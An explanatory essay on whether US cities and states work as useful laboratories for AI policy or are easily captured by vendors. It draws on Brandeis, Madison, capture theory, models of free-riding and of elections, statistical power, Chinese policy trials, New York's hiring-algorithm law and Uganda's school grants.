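# Cities and states as testing grounds for AI rules, and their capture by vendors

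## Two claims about small governments and AI

In the United States, cities, counties and states write many of the rules on how public bodies may use artificial intelligence (AI), and they buy much of the AI that police and other local services use. One city council can forbid its police to run face-matching software while the council in the next town pays for it. Some people make the laboratory argument, that this is a good way to make rules for a new technology because many small governments try different things, each can look at what happened elsewhere, and a mistake hurts one town instead of the whole country. Others reply that a small government is the easiest kind for a company to steer. A firm that sells cameras may need to win over only a police chief and a handful of council members, who often serve part-time, and few residents will hear about the contract. Critics call this danger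 capture, meaning that a private group steers a public decision toward its own interest and away from what informed residents would choose.

Both claims are older than AI, and both can be true of the same town. A vendor (a company that sells or gives a system to a government) might talk a town into buying a product, and the town might still learn something useful from it. But the claims conflict on whether a national legislature should leave AI rules to smaller governments or replace those rules with one of its own.

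### Who decides what

A Hoover Institution (2024) chapter on American federalism quotes James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, who described the national government's powers as "few and defined" and the states' as "numerous and indefinite". Policing fell to the states, which left most of it to cities and counties. Congress can override state law in fields where the Constitution gives it power, such as commerce between states, and it can attach conditions to the money it grants. A state legislature has more power over its cities than Congress has over the states. It can set one rule for every police department in the state, or take away a city's power to make a rule at all. Lawyers call this removal of power preemption, and Congress can do it to the states too.

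A city council passes local laws (ordinances) and adopts the budget. The mayor, or in many cities a manager the council hires, runs the administration and usually appoints the police chief. The police department chooses its equipment and writes instructions for its officers. So a council that dislikes a police tool can normally forbid it or refuse to fund it, if it knows the tool exists. County sheriffs are a partial exception, since voters elect most of them directly.

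Other countries divide these powers differently. Most French police officers answer to national ministries, Germany's states run most of its policing, and regional forces in England and Wales work under Parliament's laws. The American evidence applies poorly where a town can neither ban nor buy a police technology.

### The ice case and the laboratory

The image of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a U.S. Supreme Court case about ice-making. In 1925 Oklahoma had declared ice-making a public business and required anyone entering it to get a licence from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants already met the local need. The New State Ice Company held a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When Liebmann began to build a rival plant without a licence, the company sued to stop him. The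 majority sided with Liebmann and held that a state cannot save an unconstitutional restriction by calling it an experiment. Brandeis wrote that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its people wished, and could test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

Brandeis was urging other judges to hesitate before they stopped a legislature from trying something, and he claimed the power to experiment for the nation as well as for the states. The familiar version of his image adds that states "can then learn from the experiences of other states", as Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) puts it. That is fair to his spirit, since he had just praised trial and error in science. But he claimed only that an experiment would not put other states at risk, not that they would learn from it, and a state that waits for another's results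 avoids the burden of producing its own. His legal view eventually prevailed. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the decision he dissented from, but later rulings that recognise broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it.

Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, applies the laboratory image to AI and calls the states "regulators of first resort" where Congress has been slow. One of Kohler's examples is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but still defended a California-only approach, especially if Congress did not act. Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), disputes the promise that other states bear no risk. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state law that changes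 the training changes the product for millions of people who had no vote on it. This is a serious objection to state laws on AI developers, but a much weaker one to a city's rule for its own police, because that rule doesn't bind police in the next county.

### Madison's fear of small societies

The opposing claim is older and comes from Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to accept the new Constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He argued that a small society has few distinct interests, so a majority is more likely to share one, and its members live close together and can easily agree on a plan. In a larger society, a majority with a common motive is rarer, and the people who share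 the motive have more trouble finding one another and acting together.

Modern writers use this passage to argue about special interests. A Mercatus Center essay credits Madison with seeing that such interests often push local governments into restricting trade. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) traces the common belief that lower governments are easier to capture to Madison's essay, though the paper's own model does not support a general conclusion.

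Madison feared majority factions, and a camera company is a minority one. He thought the majority would defeat a minority faction "by regular vote". A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy treats this as a flaw in Madison's essay, because voters cannot defeat a policy they have never heard of and a small group organises more easily than a large public. With that correction, the argument fits police contracts much better, since few residents read them. The post also gives two points in favour of smaller governments. A captured national government harms far more people, and it is easier to leave a state than a country.

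Two less famous remarks in Madison's essay apply better to vendors than the passage about majorities. He warned that men of "sinister designs" might win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters, and he expected this to be harder in large electorates. He also observed that the more people who must agree to a dishonest plan, the more distrust hampers it. Distrust hardly hampers a contract that needs only one signature. But he also thought that a representative with too many constituents knows too little about their local circumstances, so he was content to leave local matters to the state legislatures.

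### Three technologies that police buy

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with those for faces in a database, often of arrest or driving licence photographs. It returns the closest candidates, and an officer or analyst judges whether any of them is the right person. Police commonly use it after an incident, for example on a still from a shop's camera. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and sends an alert when someone resembles a face on a watchlist. In both cases, someone must decide how close a resemblance counts as a match. A looser setting finds more of the people police are looking for but also returns more strangers, and a bigger database contains more lookalikes.

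Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Place-based systems use the type, time and address of past reported crimes to mark small areas where officers should patrol on the next shift. Person-based systems score individuals using records such as earlier arrests. Both kinds depend on police data. Officers record more offences where they patrol more, so a forecast can send them back to the same streets whether or not those streets have more crime.

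A licence plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a patrol car, whose software reads the plate of every passing vehicle and stores it with the time and place. Many systems also log a car's make and colour, so police can search for it without knowing the plate. The software checks each plate against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts officers at once to any match. The stored records raise the larger privacy question, because a search can show where a car went over days or weeks, and most drivers in the database are not suspected of any crime. Departments often share their records with one another, so a town council's decision about cameras also has effects outside the town.

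American police buy these systems locally because the country has thousands of separate police departments and sheriff's offices, each with its own chief and budget, and no national ministry equips them. Federal and state grants may pay part of the bill, but the local agency usually picks the product. Vendors therefore sell town by town, and each town judges the sales pitch with whatever staff it has.

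### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure, and they propose a stricter definition. Capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited does not prove capture.

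That definition concerns regulators, but its core also applies to a city that signs a police contract as a customer. To show that a small government was captured, one needs to show a route of influence and a decision that informed residents would not have made. A journalist or auditor can document the route, which might be a campaign donation, a job offer to an official, an ordinance that the vendor drafted, or a sales claim that the vendor knew to be false. It is much harder to establish what informed residents would have chosen. The best evidence is often what a council or its voters did once the facts came out, but this is imperfect because crime rates and political moods change in the meantime.

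The ice case shows how easy it is to misjudge who was behind a law. Incumbents, meaning established firms that gain from keeping or shaping the rules, benefited from the Oklahoma law, but that does not tell us whether they procured it or whether Oklahomans wanted it anyway. Brandeis himself granted that the law fostered monopoly and that this was "its design". The ice industry had accepted it, and Liebmann's lawyers said its sole purpose was to protect New State Ice and a few other large interests. But New State Ice's lawyers said that the state commission had asked for wider powers for years, and Brandeis pointed to 375 formal complaints against ice companies in 1924 and to testimony that only six or seven localities had even "a semblance of competition".

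A council's decision can look like capture from outside when it has another cause. The most common such cause is probably a sincere wish for more policing. After a run of car thefts, residents may demand cameras, and the council would have bought them from some company regardless of what the vendor did. Carpenter makes the general point in the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a match between policy and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation, or public and private interests that happen to coincide. Honest persuasion is also easy to mistake for capture. A vendor that changes a council's mind with accurate figures has influenced the decision but left the council better informed.

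Lack of staff or expertise is the hardest of the three to separate from capture. A town with nobody who can check a vendor's accuracy claim will tend to believe it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information gap, rapid innovation and concentrated resources among the reasons technology regulation is prone to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts deference to firms' expertise as a form of capture that need not be corrupt. Its warning is about a central AI regulator, so the weakness is not limited to towns. Under the strict definition, ignorance becomes capture only when the vendor deliberately exploits it. The two problems need different remedies, because a town that lacks expertise needs an independent adviser, who will do little about a chief who hopes to work for the vendor.

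Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no policy or a wholly new one, and weak when the policy still does some good but less than it should. A camera network that helps solve thefts at twice a fair price might be a case of weak capture. Firms can also use their influence to loosen rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An example would be a vendor getting a reporting requirement removed from an ordinance. Carpenter and Moss admit that their demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases. That risk is considerable with vendors, because private conversations leave few records.

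### Five questions for reading the evidence

Five questions help distinguish a useful local experiment from a decision captured by a vendor, though some cases will be a bit of both.

1. Did governments choose differently? If forty towns sign the same vendor's standard contract, they have run one trial forty times, and nobody has a town without the product to compare them with.

2. Did anyone measure the result, and who? In the ice case, some of the testimony that service had improved came from the secretary of the ice companies' own association. He may well have been right, but a town that relies on a vendor's success figures is in the same position.

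3. Did other governments use what happened? Copying is weak evidence of learning. Arkansas passed a similar ice law in 1929, and legislators in five more states introduced bills, while Oklahoma's law was only a few years old. A government that has learned something can name the result that changed its mind.

4. Who started the system and who paid for it? Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work behind new state policies. Civil liberties groups draft ordinances just as companies do, so an outside origin does not settle the matter, but it shows where to look for a route of influence.

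5. Could the government reverse the decision? Brandeis defended the ice monopoly partly because a commission could end it when the public interest required. A council may hold the same power on paper and still find that it has signed for several years, or that other agencies already hold copies of its data.

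## When local experiments produce knowledge

The laboratory argument assumes that governments choose different policies, someone measures the effects, the results become public, and other governments adopt what worked. Every step after the first needs people with time, data and a reason to do the work, and a small government may have no such people.

Comparing towns that made different choices is informative only if the towns are similar enough, or if there are enough of them for their other differences to average out. To measure a policy's effect, a town needs records from before the change, which it cannot create afterward. Towns have to publish failures as well as successes, because readers who see only successes will overrate every product. It makes sense for another town to adopt a policy only if it resembles the first town in whatever made the policy work.

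Towns also affect one another. If plate readers in one town push car thieves into the next, thefts there will rise, and comparing the two towns will overstate how well the readers work. Golden and Levinson (2024), in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, accept that states can host something close to a field experiment, but they object to the word "laboratory" partly because states are poorly isolated from one another. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, place policy experiments on a continuum of rigour, based partly on how far the design controls for other explanations of the result. A council that passes an ordinance and waits to see what happens is near the less rigorous end.

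### Why each city would rather wait

Suppose it costs 10 to pilot an AI tool and evaluate it honestly, and the resulting knowledge is worth 3 to each of 20 cities. Together the cities would gain 60, but a city that paid the whole bill would lose 7, so none does. Four cities could split the bill at 2.5 each and come out slightly ahead, but each would rather be among the sixteen that pay nothing, which economists call free-riding. A state or national grant of a little over 7 would make the pilot worthwhile for a single city.

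In this example, the evaluation doesn't get done, though the tool may sell very well. If a police chief thinks a camera is worth its price, the town will buy it even if nobody plans to study the results. So hundreds of towns can adopt a product while almost nobody learns whether it works.

Politics makes the problem worse. Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) pioneered the formal study of free-riding between governments whose politicians want to stay in office. A mayor whose experiment fails may lose votes. If the experiment succeeds, mayors elsewhere can copy it at a fraction of the cost and without the risk, so each mayor has a good reason to wait for someone else to go first.

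*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) examines what kind of policy a government will try when its neighbours can copy it, a question earlier models left out. The paper models two districts whose residents want somewhat different things. The policy options are points on a line, which could run from a total ban on facial recognition to unrestricted use. Each district picks a point, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve the policy at that point. After seeing both results, each district either keeps its own policy or switches to its neighbour's. Switching is less attractive the further the neighbour's policy is from what the district's own residents want.

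Free-riding can prevent worthwhile experiments. Suppose an experiment costs 0.3 and has an even chance of success, and that a success is worth 1 to each district that can use it. A district on its own expects a benefit of 0.5, which exceeds the cost, so it goes ahead. If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the district's own trial helps it only if that trial succeeds and the neighbour's fails. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected benefit falls to 0.25 and the district waits. But the second trial would have been worth 0.5 to the two districts together, more than its cost, because both could have used its success.

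Callander and Harstad show that when the two districts are self-interested and their tastes differ moderately, each may choose a policy more extreme than its own residents would like, purely to make copying unattractive and force the neighbour to run its own trial. If they cared about their joint welfare, each would instead shift its experiment part of the way towards what the other wants, so that a success would be easier to copy. Within this middle range, the more alike the self-interested districts' tastes are, the further apart their policies end up. When tastes are nearly identical, deterring copying isn't worthwhile, so one district experiments and the other copies. When tastes are very different, each chooses the policy that suits it and may learn nothing useful from the other.

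Indifference is enough to make local experiments less useful to others than they could be. A state chooses the policy that fits it best because, as Callander told Stanford GSB (2015), his university's business school, "I just don't benefit if you learn from my experiment." This weaker version of the mechanism is much more plausible, since a council is unlikely to choose its facial recognition rule in order to make it less useful to the next town.

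The model's remedy is a central government that lets the districts experiment and later imposes one policy on both. Each district wants the centre to pick its policy, which gives it a reason to experiment and may also push it towards a policy the other could accept. Harmonisation leaves one district with a policy that fits it less well, even when both experiments succeeded. A national rule can reward local trials only if it comes after them, since before then the government has no results to choose from.

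*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) gives more support to Brandeis's view. In its model, a central government can test only one policy at a time, while local governments can test several at once. Each local policymaker learns more from trying something new than from repeating a neighbour's trial, so the wish to free-ride can produce variety. An unusual trial in Strumpf's model gives everyone more information, whereas in Callander and Harstad's model a district may choose an unusual policy because nobody else will want it.

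### How little one city's figures can show

Suppose the first city to adopt a tool averages 100 killings a year, and the tool prevents 10 percent of them, so the expected number falls to 90. Killings also vary by chance from year to year. The simplest model of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its average. When the city compares the year before with the year after, the two variances, 100 and 90, add up to 190. The square root of 190, about 14, is the standard error of the difference, which is the typical amount that chance alone will change it.

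So the city is looking for a drop of 10 killings in a comparison that chance typically moves by 14. Even if the tool works, the city has only about an 11 percent chance of getting a result that passes the usual test of statistical significance, and there is a better than one-in-five chance that killings will rise. If 100 such cities buy a tool that does nothing, killings will still fall by 10 or more in roughly 25 of them, and the vendor can truthfully cite those drops in its advertising.

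Pooling cities makes an effect easier to detect, because the expected drop in killings grows in proportion to the number of cities while the standard error grows only with its square root. With 15 cities, the expected drop is 150 and the standard error is about 53. That ratio of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. All 15 cities would have to use the same tool in much the same way and count killings over the same period. Under the laboratory argument, towns should make different choices, but when only one town makes a particular choice, there will usually be too little data to judge it.

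The estimate of 15 cities is also too low, because killings are not independent. One shooting can provoke another, which makes the yearly count vary more than the Poisson model assumes. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the tool's effect from nationwide changes. If killings fall by 10 percent nationwide that year, the drop in the 15 cities will look like an effect of the software. Comparing them with cities that did not adopt the tool addresses this problem, but killings in those cities also vary by chance, so the study now needs about 31 cities with the tool and 31 without.

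Smaller places have too few killings to study on their own. A simple before-and-after study would need about 750 towns with two killings a year each. More common crimes are easier to study. In a city with 2,000 car thefts a year, a 10 percent cut means 200 fewer thefts against a standard error of about 62, so the drop would stand out from Poisson variation. But car thefts rise and fall for many other reasons, so the city still needs a comparison group. It can create one by using the tool in some districts or on some shifts, chosen at random, and not in others. Evaluators of predictive policing have also had to deal with random variation and the need for a comparison group.

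### Trials that flatter the policy

A national government can run policy experiments without local autonomy by trying different policies in different regions, as Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*. China has done this on a scale few countries can match, and its experience shows what can go wrong even when the central government collects the results.

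In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) found that most of the country's policy experiments since 1980 took place in favourable locations. They also found that local politicians made special efforts that nobody repeated when the policy went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for this when it interpreted the results. The detailed figures come from their 2021 working paper, which used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments. In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the places that took part were richer on average than those that did not, compared with about half expected by chance. When Wang and Yang tested each experiment separately, they could statistically rule out a representative choice of sites in 50.5 percent.

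Career incentives and patronage account for nearly half of this tilt. Taking part in a successful trial improved a local politician's chances of promotion, so politicians with a career ahead of them had reason to join and to make the policy look good. Local governments spent about 5 percent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but this extra spending did not occur when the policy reached the rest of the country. On average, the effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller after national rollout than at the trial sites.

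One experiment gave county governments more control over their own budgets. The counties that joined early were relatively rich, and richer counties benefited from the reform while poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had roughly no net effect. China ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide. In other cases the central government was easier to mislead. When a windfall from land sales unrelated to the policy doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

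No ministry assigns police software to American towns, and Wang and Yang cite research that found much less of this tilt among the states that adopt new policies first. Still, a vendor that offers free trials faces similar temptations. It will prefer a well-run department with an enthusiastic chief. It may also send its own engineers to make sure everything works, while the next town will get the standard installation and a help line.

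Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, studied how policy ideas spread between local governments in China, using 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 to find where each idea first appeared. About 80 percent started with local governments, and roughly two-thirds of those spread to several other prefectures (the level below the province) within three years. But adoption of a policy fell by about 40 percent as soon as the politician who had created it left office. If other places had been adopting the policy because it worked, its creator leaving should hardly have mattered. Cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion were also less likely to learn from each other.

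Yet uniform orders from Beijing did worse, at least in industrial policy. After 2013 the central government took more control, and Luo and colleagues found that its industrial policies were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local industry and investment. Some provinces with little wind had to build wind farms. The researchers estimated that the economic costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits. Even if local governments learn badly from one another, they may still know their own circumstances better than the central government does.

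### Learning and copying among American cities

The best American evidence on the last step of the argument comes from smoking laws. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied the 675 cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or made it harder for minors to get cigarettes. They wanted to know why a law in one city makes the same law more likely in another. A council might have learned from the other city's experience, or it might simply want to resemble a place it admires.

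To separate these motives, they measured each separately. For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived in cities with the same law. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city in the state had adopted it. They also measured competition by counting the people in nearby cities without the law, because a restaurant owner might fear that smokers will drive ten miles to eat elsewhere. They recorded whether the state had passed its own law and whether that law took away the cities' power to act.

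All of these mattered, but which mattered most depended on the size of the city. Each additional percent of the state's population covered by such a law raised the odds of adoption by 3.2 percent in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 percent in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute this difference in learning to the bigger and more professional governments of large cities. Imitation had a stronger effect on smaller cities. If the nearest bigger city had the law, the odds rose by 59 percent for a city of 50,000 and 34 percent for a city of 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million people. Fear of losing business to a neighbour of equal size disappeared at around 147,000 people.

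The timing of adoptions supports their reading. A council that wants to look like its bigger neighbour has no reason to wait for results, so imitation should fade quickly, while evidence stays relevant for years. Two years after the other cities had acted, the imitation effect was only about half as strong, while the learning effect had fallen by less than a quarter. Cities rarely repealed these laws, so the Ford School of Public Policy's summary, *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, is slightly wrong to say that the copied policies themselves tended to be short-lived.

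The weak point is the measure of learning, which captures only an opportunity to learn. It shows that many people already live under the law, but nobody checked what evidence the councils had read. Shipan and Volden acknowledge this and argue that the measure is reasonable for smoking laws. Repeals were scarce and health research showed that the laws worked, so wide adoption was a fair sign of success. They add that without such evidence it would be harder to tell what cities learn from one another. Police technology often lacks such evidence. If 500 departments had plate readers and none had evaluated them, this measure would still record a large opportunity to learn.

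Counting adoptions can be misleading. When North Carolina decided to stop its local governments from regulating smoking, it gave them three months to pass rules that would survive the change. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before. The policy spread quickly because the councils faced a deadline, and they had no new evidence about smoking. In general, a state law that removed local power cut the odds of a new city law by 94 percent, and large cities were no better protected than small ones.

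The study excludes places with fewer than 50,000 people, and many of the towns that buy police technology are that small. If the pattern continues below that size, these towns will imitate more and learn less than any city in the sample. This is an extrapolation, but it is what one would expect of a council with no research staff.

### Who runs the experiment

Small governments often adopt new policies even though they have few staff and good reasons to wait. The outside networks that Tyler and Gerken describe help explain why, because they do most of the work and give elected officials a reason to support the policy.

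Iowa's law on public sector unions, for example, drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model bills. Republicans passed the law soon after the 2016 elections gave them full control of the state government for the first time in nearly two decades. A think tank in a national conservative network published briefs supporting the bill, and the state chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, pressed lawmakers to promise publicly to vote for it.

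This largely solves the free-rider problem. A national organisation with members in all 20 cities from the earlier example cares about the whole gain of 60, so it will pay 10 for the pilot. It can draft an ordinance once and offer it to every city. It can also pass lessons from one council to the next, which the councils have little reason to do themselves.

Such a group may not want to find out whether its policy works. An organisation that already believes in a policy will introduce it where it has allies, much as ambitious Chinese officials put their trials in rich counties. It has little reason to publish a disappointing result. If it gets the same text adopted in many towns at once, those towns will not have tried different things. However, 15 towns with identical rules would meet the sample-size requirement, provided that somebody independent collects the figures and that similar towns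 without the rule exist for comparison.

Tyler and Gerken defend the claim that decentralised government produces many new policies, but weaken the claim that it produces knowledge about them. Advocacy groups with opposing aims can supply some of that knowledge, because each has a motive to publicise the other's failures. This works better where both sides have money. A vendor that hopes to sell to all 20 cities will also pay for the pilot that no single city would fund, often by offering a free trial. If the trial goes badly, its opponents may be a few local volunteers who have never seen the data.

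### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few local AI rules that outsiders have checked. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

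The core of the audit is a ratio of selection rates. If the software selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer can post a poor ratio and continue to use the tool. The council relied on publicity instead, so the law's design depends on employers posting their results.

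The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in these decisions. The city's consumer and worker protection department then wrote rules that defined this phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone.

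For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit might use no such software or might have concluded that its software falls outside the rules. The title refers to this uncertainty. Nearly all of the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Readers cannot tell from the published results whether the tools are that fair or whether employers with worse ratios decided they were not covered.

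New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, which suits this law poorly because a candidate who never receives a notice does not know that software scored the application.

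Local Law 144 has produced almost no evidence on whether bias audits make hiring fairer, because nobody has the figures to compare hiring before and after. But work by university researchers, their students and a state auditor has shown a good deal about how to write such a law, and any council can now use their findings for free. If employers can exempt themselves without telling anyone, no one can calculate how many comply. Another city could avoid this problem cheaply by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a statement each year, including those that use no automated hiring tool.

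## When small governments are easier to capture

Madison thought that a faction faces fewer opponents in a small society, but he never worked out how a town and a nation would each respond to the same lobby. Bardhan and Mookherjee, economists who study developing countries, did so with a model of an election. Governments in those countries have often hesitated to hand schools and welfare to villages for fear that the local rich would take the benefits, but the model covers any elected government. In the model, several things make a government easier to capture, and some of them tend to accompany small size, though small size itself is not one of them.

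### How a lobby buys policy

Two parties compete in the election. Each announces a policy and keeps to it if it wins. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich. Some voters in each class are informed, meaning that they vote partly on how well off each party's policy would leave them, while the rest respond to campaign spending. All voters also have some loyalty to one party, and this loyalty shifts unpredictably between elections.

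Only the rich have a lobby. Some of them pay into it and the others free-ride. The lobby offers each party campaign money, and offers more if the party's policy is better for the rich. A party that moves towards the lobby's wishes loses some informed voters in the other two classes, but it can spend the extra money on winning uninformed ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee show that a party trying to win will choose the policy that gives this sum its highest value:

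βₚαₚUₚ + βₘαₘUₘ + βᵣ(αᵣ + ℓχG)Uᵣ

The subscripts p, m and r stand for poor, middle-income and rich. β is a class's share of the population, α is the informed share of that class, and U is how well off the policy leaves one of its members. Whatever multiplies U is the weight that the party gives to that class. For the poor and the middle class, the weight is just their informed members as a share of all voters. The rich get the same plus a bonus that depends on ℓχG. Here ℓ is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, and G is the party's chance of winning, which matters because a promise from a losing party is worth nothing to the lobby. The remaining symbol, χ, measures how well campaign money wins votes:

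χ = h(1 − βₚαₚ − βₘαₘ − βᵣαᵣ)

The term in brackets is the uninformed share of all voters, and h measures how strongly spending sways them. If everyone were informed, χ would be zero, spending would have no effect, and each class would carry weight in proportion to its size.

In this example, 40 percent of people are poor, 40 percent are middle-income and 20 percent are rich, h is 1, and each party has an even chance of winning (G = 0.5). The local column in the table assumes that fewer voters are informed, especially among the poor, because national politics gets more news coverage. It also assumes that the local rich are better organised because they know one another. These inputs do not describe any real place.

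| | National | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Informed share of the poor | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Informed share of the middle class | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Informed share of the rich | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of the rich who fund the lobby (ℓ) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Power of campaign money (χ) | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Policy weight of the poor | 32% | 20% |
| Policy weight of the middle class | 38% | 30% |
| Policy weight of the rich | 30% | 50% |

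Nationally, ℓχG is 0.3 × 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.057. That gives the rich a weight of 0.2 × 0.957, or about 0.19, out of a total of 0.63. Locally, ℓχG is 0.192, and the rich have a weight of about 0.20 out of a total of 0.40. Their weight barely changes, but their share rises from about 30 to about 50 percent, mainly because so many poor and middle-income voters drop out of the sum.

The lobby therefore accounts for little of the difference between national and local politics. If the law banned campaign contributions, the rich would still have 29 percent of the weight nationally and 44 percent locally. If contributions stayed legal but local voters became as well informed as national ones, the rich would have about 32 percent locally. The gap in how informed the classes are also matters more than how informed voters are overall. Halving the informed share of every class in the national example raises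 the weight of the rich only to about 33 percent.

### Why a national government may be no better

In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, local and national elections produce the same policy if all districts are identical, including in their loyalties, and if voters are as informed and lobbies as organised locally as they are nationally. Madison's conclusion that small governments are easier to capture follows if voters pay less attention to local politics or if the local lobby is better organised. But other plausible changes to the model make local government harder to capture.

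Local elections may be harder to predict. Local swings partly cancel out across a country, so a party with a national lead can be fairly sure of winning, but a single swing might defeat it in one town. A lobby pays less for a promise from a party that might lose, so this uncertainty reduces capture. The effect is small in the local example above, where raising the leading party's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent would raise the weight of the rich in its policy from about 50 to 53 percent. The effect can also reverse. If half the towns reliably elect one party and half the other, the local results are nearly certain while the national contest is close, so there is more capture in the towns. Many American cities have elected the same party for decades.

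A national party can also raise money anywhere and spend it in the districts where most voters are uninformed, while a local party has to spend its money on its own voters, however well informed they are. Each contribution to a national party therefore wins more votes, so the lobby buys influence more cheaply. In the simplest version of the model, this makes the national government as captured as the most captured local one. If extra spending in one district has less and less effect, the national government's level of capture falls somewhere between those of the least and most captured local ones.

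In the model, unequal districts have more uninformed voters, so handing power to local governments would increase capture there and reduce it in equal districts. Average capture nationwide might hardly change, even as residents of some towns became much worse off.

*Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2002), a longer version of the argument, adds that coalition governments and proportional representation limit capture at the national level. When parties share power, policy is a compromise between their platforms, so a lobby gets less from having one of them on its side. Both versions conclude that theory alone cannot settle which level is easier to capture, and that the answer probably depends on the place and its political system.

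### A vendor has no votes

The lobby in the model consists of the district's own rich residents, and most of their local advantage in the example came from their own informed votes. An outside company that sells cameras has no votes. A rough way to add such a vendor to the model is to treat its profit as one more interest with no voters behind it. A dollar of profit then has a weight of χG in the formula, which is 0.32 in the local example and 0.19 in the national one, compared with 1 for a dollar that goes to an informed resident. The small government is still easier to influence, but only because fewer of its voters are informed.

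A single company also has no free-riders, so it is as well organised in Washington as in a small town. Madison's point that people with a shared interest can combine more easily in a small place therefore doesn't apply to it. But a vendor, like a national advocacy group, can reuse the same text in hundreds of towns, and the model leaves out this advantage.

In the model, influence comes through campaign money, but a police contract may never come up in a campaign. Vendors often deal directly with police departments, whose chiefs do not run for office. The model fits better where well-off homeowners want cameras to protect their property, because the vendor then has the support of a local elite that votes. It fits state laws on AI developers less well. Many AI companies would prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. That is hard to explain if they find small governments easier to capture,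 although a single rule would also reduce their compliance costs.

### Where Uganda's school money went

Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, traced a grant that Uganda's central government paid for textbooks, chalk and other school supplies. The grant was a fixed sum per pupil, and district offices were meant to pass it on to the schools. In 1996 surveyors visited 250 government primary schools and compared the schools' records for 1991 to 1995 with what the central government had paid out. On average, schools had received 13 percent of the money. In a typical year, 73 percent of schools received less than 5 percent of what they were due.

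The money disappeared in the districts. The central ministries had released almost all of it, under checks that included audits by World Bank staff, and the districts' own books showed that they had received it. Anecdotes the surveyors collected suggest that much of the missing money paid for local politics, including allowances for councillors. On the day a payment arrived, well-connected citizens and local politicians would meet district officials to decide how to use it. Few parents or teachers knew the grant existed, but teachers did know what their salaries should be. Reinikka and Svensson suggest that officials diverted supply money rather than salaries because nobody would notice.

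Schools in poorer communities lost more of the grant. For the average school, a 1 percent higher community income was associated with receiving an extra 0.3 percentage points of the grant. Reinikka and Svensson explain this as a kind of bargaining, in which an official gives each school just enough to stop it from finding out what it is owed and protesting. A poor community can't mount much of a protest, so its school gets very little.

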